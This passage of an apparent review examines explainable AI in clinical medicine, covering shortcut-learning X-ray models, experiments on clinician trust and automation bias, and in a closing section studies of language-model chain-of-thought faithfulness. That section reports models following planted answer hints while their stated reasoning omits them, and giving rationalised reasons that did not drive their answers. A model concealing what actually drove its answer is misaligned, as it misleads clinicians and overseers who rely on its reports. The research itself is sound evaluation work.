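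Experts needed medical knowledge to judge that the asthma pattern was dangerous. The model showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk and cancer raised it, but not that only the asthma pattern was a problem. Other patterns were harder for experts to judge, such as the jumps in predicted risk at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, and that the second might occur because doctors treat the very old differently, or could be an artefact.

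People can miss such problems even in readable models. The later model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too received earlier or more aggressive care. Caruana and colleagues write that researchers on the original project hadn't recognised either pattern, although they had readable models of the same data. The asthma rule was a strong reason to distrust the models, but finding nothing else suspicious would have been only weak evidence that they were reliable.

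Repairing the model is also partly guesswork. Caruana and colleagues suggest removing the asthma term or changing it so that asthma raises the risk. The data can't show how much to raise it, because they presumably include few patients with asthma who went without intensive care. Wheezing was also among the 46 inputs, so removing the asthma term might leave some of the same pattern in the model.

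### Claims about the disease and claims about the model

Someone who saw the asthma rule might conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may mistake the associations in an explanation for causes. Oh and Jin argue that even a perfect model with a perfect explanation would not justify a conclusion about how a disease works.

They base this on the difference between calling an explanation faithful and calling a model reliable. The first describes what a model computes, while the second partly endorses the model, because its record of correct predictions gives people a reason to believe the next one. Neither judgment uses information about the causes or mechanisms of the disease, so combining them can't establish a claim about those causes.

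Oh and Jin support this with three cases. The first involves the COVID-19 networks that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied. Swapping the left/right markers of a positive and a negative X-ray changed the networks' output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The markers and the lung opacities had appeared in the same way in the explanations, and only knowledge of X-rays and of where the images came from could distinguish them.

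In the second case, a feature that isn't part of the disease predicts it in every population anyone can test. DeGrave and colleagues' data suggest that the way patients are positioned for an X-ray may be an example. A model that uses positioning and one that uses signs of disease would then make identical predictions in every test, so testing could not distinguish them.

The third case has no misleading feature. Two models are perfectly reliable, giving the correct output for every possible patient, but only one works in the same way as the disease. Both could have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist who had the model that works like the disease would form a true belief about the disease, but only by luck.

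A modeller could respond by building known causes into the model. Oh and Jin accept that the model's explanation could then describe the disease correctly, but they point out that the modeller supplied this knowledge and didn't learn it from the model.

Their conclusion is about the disease. They agree that a model's good track record can justify believing its predictions without knowing why they are right. A clinician who only wants correct predictions would have no reason to prefer one of the two perfect models over the other. The argument therefore doesn't count against relying on an opaque model, and it doesn't show that explanations are never evidence about reliability.

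In the positioning case, the two models have the same test results, but faithful explanations of them would differ. If a hospital later put all its patients in the same position, only the model that relied on positioning would fail. An explanation could reveal this risk when ordinary tests couldn't, provided somebody knew that positioning is not part of the disease and might change.

The hospital could then check the warning using an image of a patient who is ill but positioned as a healthy person would be. Oh and Jin suggest creating such an image by editing an existing one, or finding a ward that positions everyone the same way.

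The philosopher Emily Sullivan, whose work Oh and Jin draw on, calls this lack of outside support *link uncertainty*, meaning a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to represent. Sullivan argues that link uncertainty limits understanding more than opacity does. With enough evidence for the link, even an opaque model can provide a *how-possibly* explanation, which identifies a possible cause, as distinct from a *how-actually* explanation, which identifies the real one.

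Sullivan writes about understanding, but link uncertainty also affects arguments about reliability. A map that highlights an opacity is reassuring only because radiologists have good evidence, independent of any model, that opacities are a sign of pneumonia. The network that was supposed to recognise criminals by their faces had no such evidence to support it.

### Track records, instruments and experts

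Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but that none of the familiar reasons for relying on something explains why. A track record is not enough, because networks with equally good test results can behave very differently in use. Many fields also have so many unusual cases that even a large test will miss important ones.

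Duede thinks scientific instruments are a poor comparison for neural networks. A mercury thermometer is reliable because mercury always expands the same way when heated, and people could depend on this before they understood it. Computer simulations are reliable because their builders know which principles the simulations apply and when those principles hold. A neural network's reliability doesn't come from a physical process like the expansion of mercury, and nobody knows what general principles the network has learned.

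The comparison with experts doesn't fit either. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because there is a proof that another mathematician can check. Even if a network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could check them. Explanation methods don't supply reasons, because they estimate how outputs change with inputs. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, adds that a reason explanation assumes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff warns that reading heat maps as reason explanations may lead people to rely on them too much.

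Duede nevertheless sees explanation methods as the beginning of a new kind of justification, because they apply scientific observation and experiment to the model. The idea seems most promising for methods that involve experiments, such as swapping markers between X-rays. Duede doesn't say how much confidence such methods should give, or how they would show that a model is usually right.

The argument against track records is strong if the record is one test on patients like those in the training data. It is weaker against the broader evidence computational reliabilists have in mind, which includes tests in several hospitals and checks for foreseeable changes. The comparison with thermometers also helps the case for testing more than Duede allows. A network with fixed weights is as constant as mercury, since it will give the same X-ray the same score tomorrow. But the relation between X-rays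 and disease can change, and a hospital needs data on its own patients' diagnoses to detect that change.

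## Whether explanations help clinicians tell right outputs from wrong ones

Even if an explanation is weak evidence that a model is reliable, it might help a clinician judge a single output. In Ferrario and Loi's example, an explanation helped a dermatologist catch a mistake. The heat maps in Chapagai and colleagues' study did little to separate correct alarms from false ones, but no radiologist used them. A radiologist can combine a heat map with the X-ray, the patient's history and their own training, so only experiments with people can show whether the map helps.

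### Why more agreement is not enough

An explanation that makes clinicians trust a model more, or agree with it more often, doesn't necessarily help them, because they may also trust it when it is wrong. Measuring appropriate reliance requires both the share of right outputs that clinicians follow and the share of wrong outputs that they overrule. A clinician who agrees with every output scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

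Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients and is right about 800 of them. An explanation makes clinicians 10 percentage points more likely to follow any output, right or wrong:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed | 560 of 800 (70%) | 640 of 800 (80%) |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 110 of 200 (55%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Right outputs followed minus wrong outputs followed | 25 points | 25 points |
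| All outputs followed | 650 | 750 |
| Correct decisions | 670 | 730 |

The third row measures discrimination, which would be zero for someone who followed outputs at random. It doesn't change, so the clinicians are no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. They still make 60 more correct decisions, because the model is usually right. If the model were right about only 200 of the patients, the same explanation would reduce correct decisions from 580 to 520.

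Accuracy may rise in an experiment because the model is reliable and the explanation merely persuades people to use it. The same kind of explanation would do harm if the model were unreliable, so a hospital would need to know whether its model is reliable before showing the explanation to anyone.

Agreement is also a poor measure because people can reach the model's answer by themselves, as *Why not both?* (2025) points out. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for an answer before they show the output. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues count a *positive consultation* when someone switches from a wrong first answer to the model's right one, and a *negative consultation* when someone switches from a right first answer to the model's wrong one.

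### Experiments with sound and biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

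The survey had two cases without a model, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that was systematically biased. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. Accuracy without a model was 73.0%, and it changed by these amounts:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
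| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the explanations improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This result doesn't show that explanations help against a biased model, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have offset less than two-thirds of the estimated loss.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Explanations this implausible should make a reader suspicious, so they could have warned the clinicians, but the clinicians still had to work out for themselves what was wrong.

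### Where the 4.7 points come from

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) report results that look more favourable in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. They asked 113 US radiologists whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion, which seven did. All saw a score from 0 to 100 from the same model, and one randomly chosen group also saw a heat map.

The main measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the percentage of X-rays with lesions that a radiologist judged correctly and the same percentage for X-rays without lesions. It was 79.1% when radiologists saw only the score and 83.8% when they also saw the heat map. The difference of 4.7 percentage points is the effect of adding the heat map to the score. The study didn't measure the effect of giving radiologists an AI system, because every group had one.

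Senoner and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 48 Siemens factory workers, who checked 200 images of electronic products for defects. The rates of appropriate reliance were:

| | Score alone | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists: right outputs followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists: wrong outputs overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Factory workers: right outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
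| Factory workers: wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |

The factory workers followed more of the right outputs and overruled more of the wrong ones. The radiologists also followed more of the right outputs, but they overruled fewer of the wrong ones. The difference between the shares of right and wrong outputs they followed rose only from 30.1 to 32.9 percentage points, so the heat maps made them more willing to follow the model but hardly better at judging when to follow it. Senoner and colleagues attribute the gains to people following accurate predictions more often and overruling wrong ones more often, but only the factory workers overruled wrong ones more often.

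The radiologists' accuracy still rose because the model was usually right. Its published scores imply that it misjudged only five of the 50 X-rays, missing two lesions and raising three false alarms. Both groups of radiologists detected 90.4% of the lesions on average, so the whole gain came from X-rays without a lesion. The group with the heat map judged about 77% of these correctly, compared with 68% for the group without it.

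This is a real benefit, since a false alarm can send a healthy patient for an unnecessary CT scan. But an experiment with five wrong outputs is a weak test of whether heat maps help people catch a model's mistakes. The fall from 57.7% to 50.8% may also be due to chance.

### Trust that clinicians report

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-rays. The 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, saw either an area marked on the X-ray or more general reasoning with similar images from earlier examinations (Health Imaging, *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*). The kind of explanation affected their diagnostic performance and their trust, even when they weren't aware of it. Physicians' own reports of which explanations help them may therefore be unreliable.

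Much of the research on explanations in medicine relies on what clinicians report. Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, reviewed 31 evaluations of clinical decision support systems, most of which used post-hoc explanations. Clinicians viewed the system positively in 20 evaluations, neutrally in 11 and negatively in none. The typical evaluation had fewer than 25 clinicians.

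Studies that measure clinicians' performance have much more mixed results. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed studies with at least 30 health professionals each. Thirteen of these tested whether explanations affect clinicians' performance with an AI system. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. The two reviews used different selection criteria, so they are only roughly comparable, but clinicians' approval of explanations does not show that the explanations improve their decisions.

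Gambetti and colleagues describe a study in which LIME explanations of a cardiac risk model increased clinicians' confidence but didn't change their decisions. In another, on neurological disorders, clinicians who found the explanations clearer tended to perform worse. This is a good reason not to treat a high clarity rating as a sign of better decisions, though it doesn't prove that clarity caused the errors.

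A recent comparison of explanation types has the same limitation. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians the output of a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate. For each of five synthetic patients, the participants saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a rule listing conditions sufficient for the prediction. All three types of explanation increased participants' reported trust in the model and understanding of it, and attributions had the most positive effects.

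The researchers chose five patients who were all at high risk, and the model flagged every one, so the study couldn't test whether participants would distrust a false alarm or notice a missed case. The results are useful to a developer choosing a display that clinicians will like and understand, but they aren't evidence that attributions help clinicians decide which predictions to believe.

A good explanation should reduce clinicians' trust when the advice is wrong, and explanations did this in two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed. Radiologists described a similar effect in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, an interview study of cancer staging. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions, and their confidence in the system fell when the explanation exposed an error. Another type produced the strongest trust because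 it resembled clinical reasoning. A hospital that chose the type radiologists trusted more might reject the one that revealed mistakes.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

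When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly dropped from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. As Sánchez notes, wrong suggestions were far more common than they would be with a system in clinical use, and the ratings had no consequences for patients. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead even experts, but not how often this happens at work.

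A model can also mislead by failing to flag something. In another experiment Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without an AI system's prompts. For cancers the system missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the system and 39% with it.

Explanations can make a wrong suggestion more convincing, though people hope they will counteract this bias by helping readers spot and reject suggestions made for poor reasons. Jackson and colleagues found three studies in which explanations made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect recommendations.

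Two recent experiments outside medicine support this concern. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues had 218 people evaluate six job applicants using CVs and an algorithm's ratings. Three of the ratings were accurate and three were 40% too low. People who saw explanations gave evaluations closer to the inaccurate ratings than people who didn't, although the researchers had expected explanations to make the inaccurate ratings easier to notice. Explanations made little difference for the accurate ratings.

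Matschak and colleagues investigated why explanations can have this effect. In their online experiment, 200 people classified prices with an AI system's help, and some also saw feature attributions, which made the system seem more transparent. Perceived transparency was associated with abandoning correct answers in two opposing ways. The direct association was with abandoning fewer of them. But people who found the system more transparent also tended to consider it more competent and assign it more of the responsibility, which was associated with abandoning more correct answers.

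This is a plausible account of why explanations help some people and mislead others. It is less certain than the effect of showing or hiding an explanation, because the researchers randomised only the explanation. People reported their own trust and sense of responsibility, and something else about them might explain both those reports and their decisions.

### Placebo explanations

A *placebo explanation* looks like an explanation but contains no information about why the model produced its output. The imaginary program that shades the lungs on every chest X-ray would produce placebos. If these placebos increased trust as much as real heat maps did, the increase couldn't come from anything people had learned about the model.

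Malin Eiband and colleagues tested this idea in 2019 with an app that recommended meals. Thirty people received a real explanation, an empty one or none, and the empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. The study was small, didn't involve medicine and measured reported trust, so it can't show how a radiologist would respond to a meaningless heat map.

A placebo group would make experiments like those of Jabbour and Senoner easier to interpret. Both compared people who saw an explanation with people who saw none, so any effect could come from the explanation's content or simply from its presence. The radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiment followed more of both the right and the wrong outputs, as they might have if the heat map had merely reassured them. A placebo effect could hardly explain the factory workers' results. They became better at following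 right outputs and at overruling wrong ones, so they must have used something that differed between right and wrong outputs.

### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from medicine and other fields that measured how often people made correct decisions in classification tasks. People who had AI predictions with explanations outperformed people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but they outperformed people who had AI predictions alone by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

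If scores follow a normal distribution, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations means that the typical person with explanations does better than about 54% of the people without them. The radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' study gained much more, roughly half a standard deviation.

Even the small average effect may be too high, because it was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but 0.05 in those with a low risk, which was not statistically significant. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for example-based explanations and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

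Haag pooled overall accuracy, not the two rates of appropriate reliance. An average effect near zero could mean that explanations did almost nothing, or that they helped people follow right outputs but made them worse at overruling wrong ones. In the second case, the effect of explanations at a hospital would depend on how often its model was wrong.

### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from a few unusual results. When Haag removed five of the 68 comparisons between explanations and AI predictions alone, the share of variation not explained by chance dropped from 50% to 15%. Most of the remaining studies were compatible with the same small benefit.

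The unusual results may still matter, because explanations probably help more in some tasks than in others. In the factory, the heat map marked places where a product seemed to differ from a faultless one, and the workers could check those places against a picture of a faultless product. If the map marked a missing component, the picture showed whether the component should be there. Senoner and colleagues repeated this experiment with people who had no experience of the work. The heat map raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for the factory workers, presumably because checking was so easy.

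A radiologist can check whether a highlighted area of an X-ray contains an opacity, but the opacity might be a lesion, an overlapping blood vessel or something else. Deciding which takes the same judgement as reading the X-ray without help. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when people can easily verify its output, as when an endoscopist looks at a suspected polyp that the software has marked. This hypothesis fits the difference between the factory and the X-rays, but no experiment that Sánchez reviewed tested it directly.

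For an explanation to reveal an error, the error also has to be visible in it. A heat map that highlights a patient's bones could reveal an error, but one that highlights a harmless opacity resembling a lesion probably wouldn't. If the model has missed a cancer, the map may give clinicians nothing to check, because a highlighted area can't show what the model failed to find.

The reader's expertise has mixed effects. In two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, experts were less likely than others to follow incorrect advice. In another, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the model was uncertain. An expert may be better at comparing an explanation with the image, but may also need the explanation less. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with dog breeds, heat maps made people hesitate about a faulty classifier but didn't make them reject it, which suggests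 that even an easily recognised subject isn't enough for people to reject a faulty model.

How often the model is wrong in an experiment also affects the result. Half of the AI predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' survey came from a biased model, while only a tenth of the outputs in Senoner and colleagues' X-ray experiment were wrong. An explanation that makes people follow a model more will tend to look helpful in an experiment with few errors and harmful in one with many.

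Most experiments also differ from everyday hospital work. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used simulated AI systems whose advice the researchers controlled. Simulation makes it easy to include enough wrong advice, but it can't show whether clinicians would still examine explanations after months of mostly correct outputs.

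### Stated confidence and error rates

A model can provide a confidence level for an output without explaining the output. In Chapagai and colleagues' comparison, the network's confidence levels distinguished correct alarms from false ones better than its heat maps did, but this matters only if people can use those levels.

*Why not both?* reports an experiment in which 112 people predicted whether others earned more than $100,000 a year, using details such as occupation and education. They gave a first answer, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer. One group saw only the prediction, and a second also saw the model's probability for it. A third group also saw recall rates, the shares of high and low earners that the model identifies correctly. The fourth saw all of this and a feature attribution.

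Showing people the model's uncertainty was enough to improve their accuracy, mainly when they were unsure and the model was confident. Adding the attribution didn't improve accuracy further, but it helped people identify the model's important features and predict its outputs.

This agrees with earlier research that *Why not both?* describes. In one experiment, confidence scores improved people's accuracy more than explanations did. In another, adding explanations to confidence scores produced no further gain. None of these experiments involved clinicians, and predicting a stranger's income is very different from reading an X-ray.

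Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of how stated certainty affects clinicians. In one, showing the model's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but performance fell when the stated certainty was high, perhaps because of automation bias. A confidence score can therefore mislead people much as an explanation can, especially if the score is too high. But the accuracy of a confidence score is easy to test, unlike the persuasiveness of a heat map. If a model gives many diagnoses a probability of 90%, about nine in ten of them should be correct.

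Giving clinicians the model's error rate is simpler still. Senoner and colleagues didn't tell the radiologists how accurate the model was. Its scores imply that five of the eight X-rays it flagged had lesions and 40 of the 42 it cleared had none. A radiologist who knew this would have had good reason to accept most of the negative results and look again at the flagged X-rays. A hospital would need figures from its own patients, though, since lesions may be rarer there.

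No group received these two numbers, so we don't know whether they would have helped the radiologists as much as the heat map did. A better experiment would compare the score alone with the score plus either local error rates, a heat map or a placebo. It would also include enough wrong outputs to measure how often radiologists overrule them.

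## Explanations written by language models

Clinicians who see a heat map or a list of SHAP values have to work out what it means for the patient. A language model, a neural network that produces text, can give them a written explanation instead. In some systems, a separate model predicts the patient's risk, and the language model only turns that prediction's SHAP values into prose. In others, the language model itself recommends a diagnosis or treatment and writes its own reasons. The two kinds of explanation can look alike, but readers can compare the prose with the numbers behind it only when it describes SHAP values.

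### SHAP values turned into prose

*Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* describes a system of this kind, in which one model predicts whether a patient will return to the emergency department and a language model then writes an account of the patient's risk. The language model's prompt lists the SHAP values in order of size, along with the cut-offs for low and high risk and figures for comparison, such as the share of all patients who use tobacco.

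Explanations written by language models are easier to read than the SHAP values they describe. In tests of *NEURON* (2026), they scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect human judgement, against 0.558 for the SHAP values alone. They also covered features that made up 94% of the total attribution. But prose can't be more faithful to the risk model than the SHAP values it describes, and it can easily be less faithful. *HepDecide*, a prototype for liver disease, passes only the five largest contributors to its language model. In its three risk models, the top five features account for 58% to 73% of the average attribution, so the prose may leave out a good deal of what drives a prediction.

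The language model can also add information that SHAP values don't contain. One explanation in *ContextualSHAP* (2025), which also concerns liver disease, states that a feature often relates to alcohol use or bile duct problems. This may be medically correct, but it comes from the language model's general knowledge and doesn't describe anything in the risk model.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether this kind of prose helps readers judge a model's predictions. Their model forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and the readers were themselves language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the explanations. In one experiment, the readers estimated how large the error in each forecast was. They always had the input data, the SHAP values and the model's overall error figures. They made the estimate without any prose,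 with prose about that forecast, and with prose about a different week's forecast, which played the role of the placebo explanations in studies of people:

| | No prose | Prose about this week | Prose about another week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct estimates | 45.0% | 47.9% | 45.8% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |

The prose made no detectable difference to accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence regardless of its content, but the evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. The rise in confidence was statistically significant for the matching prose (p = 0.002) but fell just short of significance for the mismatched prose (p = 0.051). In a separate experiment with nearly the same comparison, adding matching prose did not significantly raise confidence (p = 0.62).

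The result for unreliable forecasts is clearer. The researchers replaced the previous weeks' consumption with values that were wrong for the season, such as very low use in winter, and ran the model on them. Readers labelled 30% of the resulting forecasts unreliable without prose, but only 15% with it. The prose described the SHAP values accurately, but it made forecasts from false data sound sensible. Readers correctly labelled ordinary forecasts reliable 95% of the time without prose and 98.3% with it. A verdict of "reliable" therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1.36 (0.95/0.70) without prose and 1.16 (0.983/0.85) with it.

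Doctors might react differently from language models, and they know more about their patients than these readers knew about the household. In critical care, the added value of giving language models risk estimates and SHAP values is still uncertain, according to *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk* (Yeh, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

### Testing a model's own reasons

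When a language model answers a medical question, it often writes out reasoning steps, called a *chain of thought*. Many researchers treat these steps as a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 and found that 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI depended on this assumption.

Outsiders test the assumption by adding a hint to the question or changing a fact in it. They then check whether the answer changes and whether the stated reasons include what changed it. They use this method because reading the steps can't show whether the assumption is true, and they can't randomise the weights of a commercial model the way researchers did with image classifiers.

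In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that the order of the options could affect models' answers without being mentioned in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave models hints that changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models of 2025 on 100 medical exam questions, with an added line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. A doctor who asks "I suspect pneumonia, do you agree?" is giving a similar hint. If the model agrees and lists good reasons for pneumonia,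 it may only be repeating the doctor's suggestion.

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before the final answer, vary widely in how often that chain acknowledges a hint that changed the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 of these models on 498 general and scientific questions, and the share of such chains that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a clinician who sees only the final answer would miss most of them.

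Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation can leave out a hint and still describe the rest of the process correctly, which is a fair objection to calling every such explanation false. When they let models write more text, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. For a clinician, though, the omission is serious if the hint is the reason the answer is wrong.

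### One case with several changes

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) includes a question about a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother was exposed to lithium and has a history of alcohol use disorder. The task is to choose the most likely additional finding. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose low parathyroid hormone. It cited the baby's physical features, the heart defect, the mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome (a genetic disorder that can affect the parathyroid glands) and underactive parathyroid glands.

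The researchers removed the text behind each cited reason and asked the question again. In another experiment, they reworded the question without removing anything:

| Change to the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Low parathyroid hormone |
| Jaw and palate removed | Low parathyroid hormone |
| Mother's substance use removed | Low parathyroid hormone |
| Heart defect removed | "Double bubble" on an X-ray, a sign of a blocked intestine |
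| First rewording | Deletion on chromosome 5 |
| Second and third rewordings | Low parathyroid hormone |

Bolla and colleagues conclude that the heart defect was a real reason and that the baby's features and the mother's substance use were rationalisations. But a rewording that kept the medical facts also changed the answer, so removing the heart defect may have changed it partly by changing the wording. A better test would compare each removal with many rewordings that keep the facts. Removing the jaw and palate features left the answer unchanged, but they may still have mattered, since the heart defect may have been enough by itself. Bolla and colleagues also count DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands as real reasons, but these are conclusions that the printed case description doesn't mention, so it is unclear what removing them involved.

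The same question could be asked with a hint, such as that a colleague suspects a blocked intestine. If the model switched its answer to the double bubble but cited only the baby's features as its reasons, its explanation would leave out the hint that had changed the answer.

Across six models and 150 questions, removing a cited reason changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. It changed 21.2% of correct answers and 39.8% of incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models reached many of the correct answers through shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that models' answers are less stable on the questions they get wrong, so almost any change can alter them. Consistent with this, removing a reason changed the answer more often on questions where a model's answers varied more between repeated runs.

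Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test by hiding the part of the question that each reasoning step quoted. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. Overall accuracy fell by one to five percentage points, although they report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them. That comparison is misleading because they calculated the rate of improvement among the few questions a model had got wrong and the rate of harm among the many it had got right.

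*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's reasoning reflects changes to the facts in a question. In a question about preventing acute mountain sickness, for example, the researchers replaced "acute" with "chronic". Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer.

For 11 models with published weights, neither the reasoning nor the answer responded to such edits in 72.9% of cases. Two clinicians who reviewed 197 edited questions found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the unchanged answers were often reasonable. Leaving the new fact out of the reasoning is harder to justify. The reasoning mentioned it in only 10.5% of cases. In the remaining 17% or so, the answer changed and the reasoning didn't mention why.

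Most of these models were small, and larger ones may do better. Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative" rather than unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. Damaging the reasoning text rarely changed the answer. All of these tests used multiple-choice questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends extending them to cases where the model writes its own list of possible diagnoses, which is closer to what a clinician would ask for.

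### Reasons that help predict the model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hint tests become less informative as newer models learn to resist hints. They measured instead how much a model's reasons help someone predict its answer for a similar patient. A reader sees the model's answer for one patient and predicts its answer for another who differs in one or two features, first without the model's reasons and then with them. The measure is

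gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers predict 70% of the answers correctly without the reasons and 80% with them, the gain is 10/30, or one third.

One study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on data about diabetes, heart disease and other subjects, with other language models as readers. The models' reasons helped these readers predict the behavior of every model, with gains of 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that reasons also helped human readers and made them more confident.

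This is good evidence that stated reasons contain information about a model's behaviour. However, Mayne and colleagues also gave readers reasons written by a model from a different family that had reached the same answer (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example). The gain was 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for a model's own reasons, so roughly nine-tenths of the benefit didn't depend on the model having any special access to its own workings. In 5% to 15% of cases, all the readers predicted wrongly after seeing the model's reasons.

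People can also predict a model's output without knowing whether it is right. If a model dismissed chest pain in every patient under 50 and gave the patient's age as its reason, its outputs would be easy to predict, but following them would be dangerous.

### Reasons as an argument

Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, then explained that it had added the digits and carried the one, as taught in school. When Lindsey and colleagues looked inside the network, they found that it also relied on something like a lookup table for sums of numbers of about that size. The explanation is a poor description of how the network reached its answer, but it is a valid proof that the answer is 95.

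A medical rationale can also be a good argument for a diagnosis but a poor description of how the model reached it. A model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justify it from textbook knowledge. Barez and colleagues accept that such a justification could help doctors verify the diagnosis, though they worry that it would encourage too much trust. For the newborn, a doctor could check that the chart records the heart defect, look up whether DiGeorge syndrome causes such defects, and measure the baby's parathyroid hormone. If everything fits, the diagnosis is well supported by the chart, the medical literature and the blood test, and it would be just as well supported if a student had guessed it.

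*Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that people must be able to verify an output but that it need not come from authentic reasoning. Some systems make verification easier. *EviGen* (2026) has the language model quote the patient's record and flags any quotation that doesn't match it. The system in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) matches patients with clinical trials. A program applies the eligibility rules, and the language model only puts the program's decision into words. The model therefore has a known decision procedure to describe, but the decision can still be wrong if the program has the wrong facts about the patient.

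Unlike the sum, a medical argument can be correct at every step and still reach the wrong conclusion because it leaves something out. A rationale for prescribing a blood thinner might accurately cite the patient's irregular heartbeat and the relevant guideline but omit a recent brain haemorrhage. To catch the mistake, the doctor has to look for reasons against the recommendation, which may mean reading the parts of the record that the rationale was supposed to save the doctor from reading.

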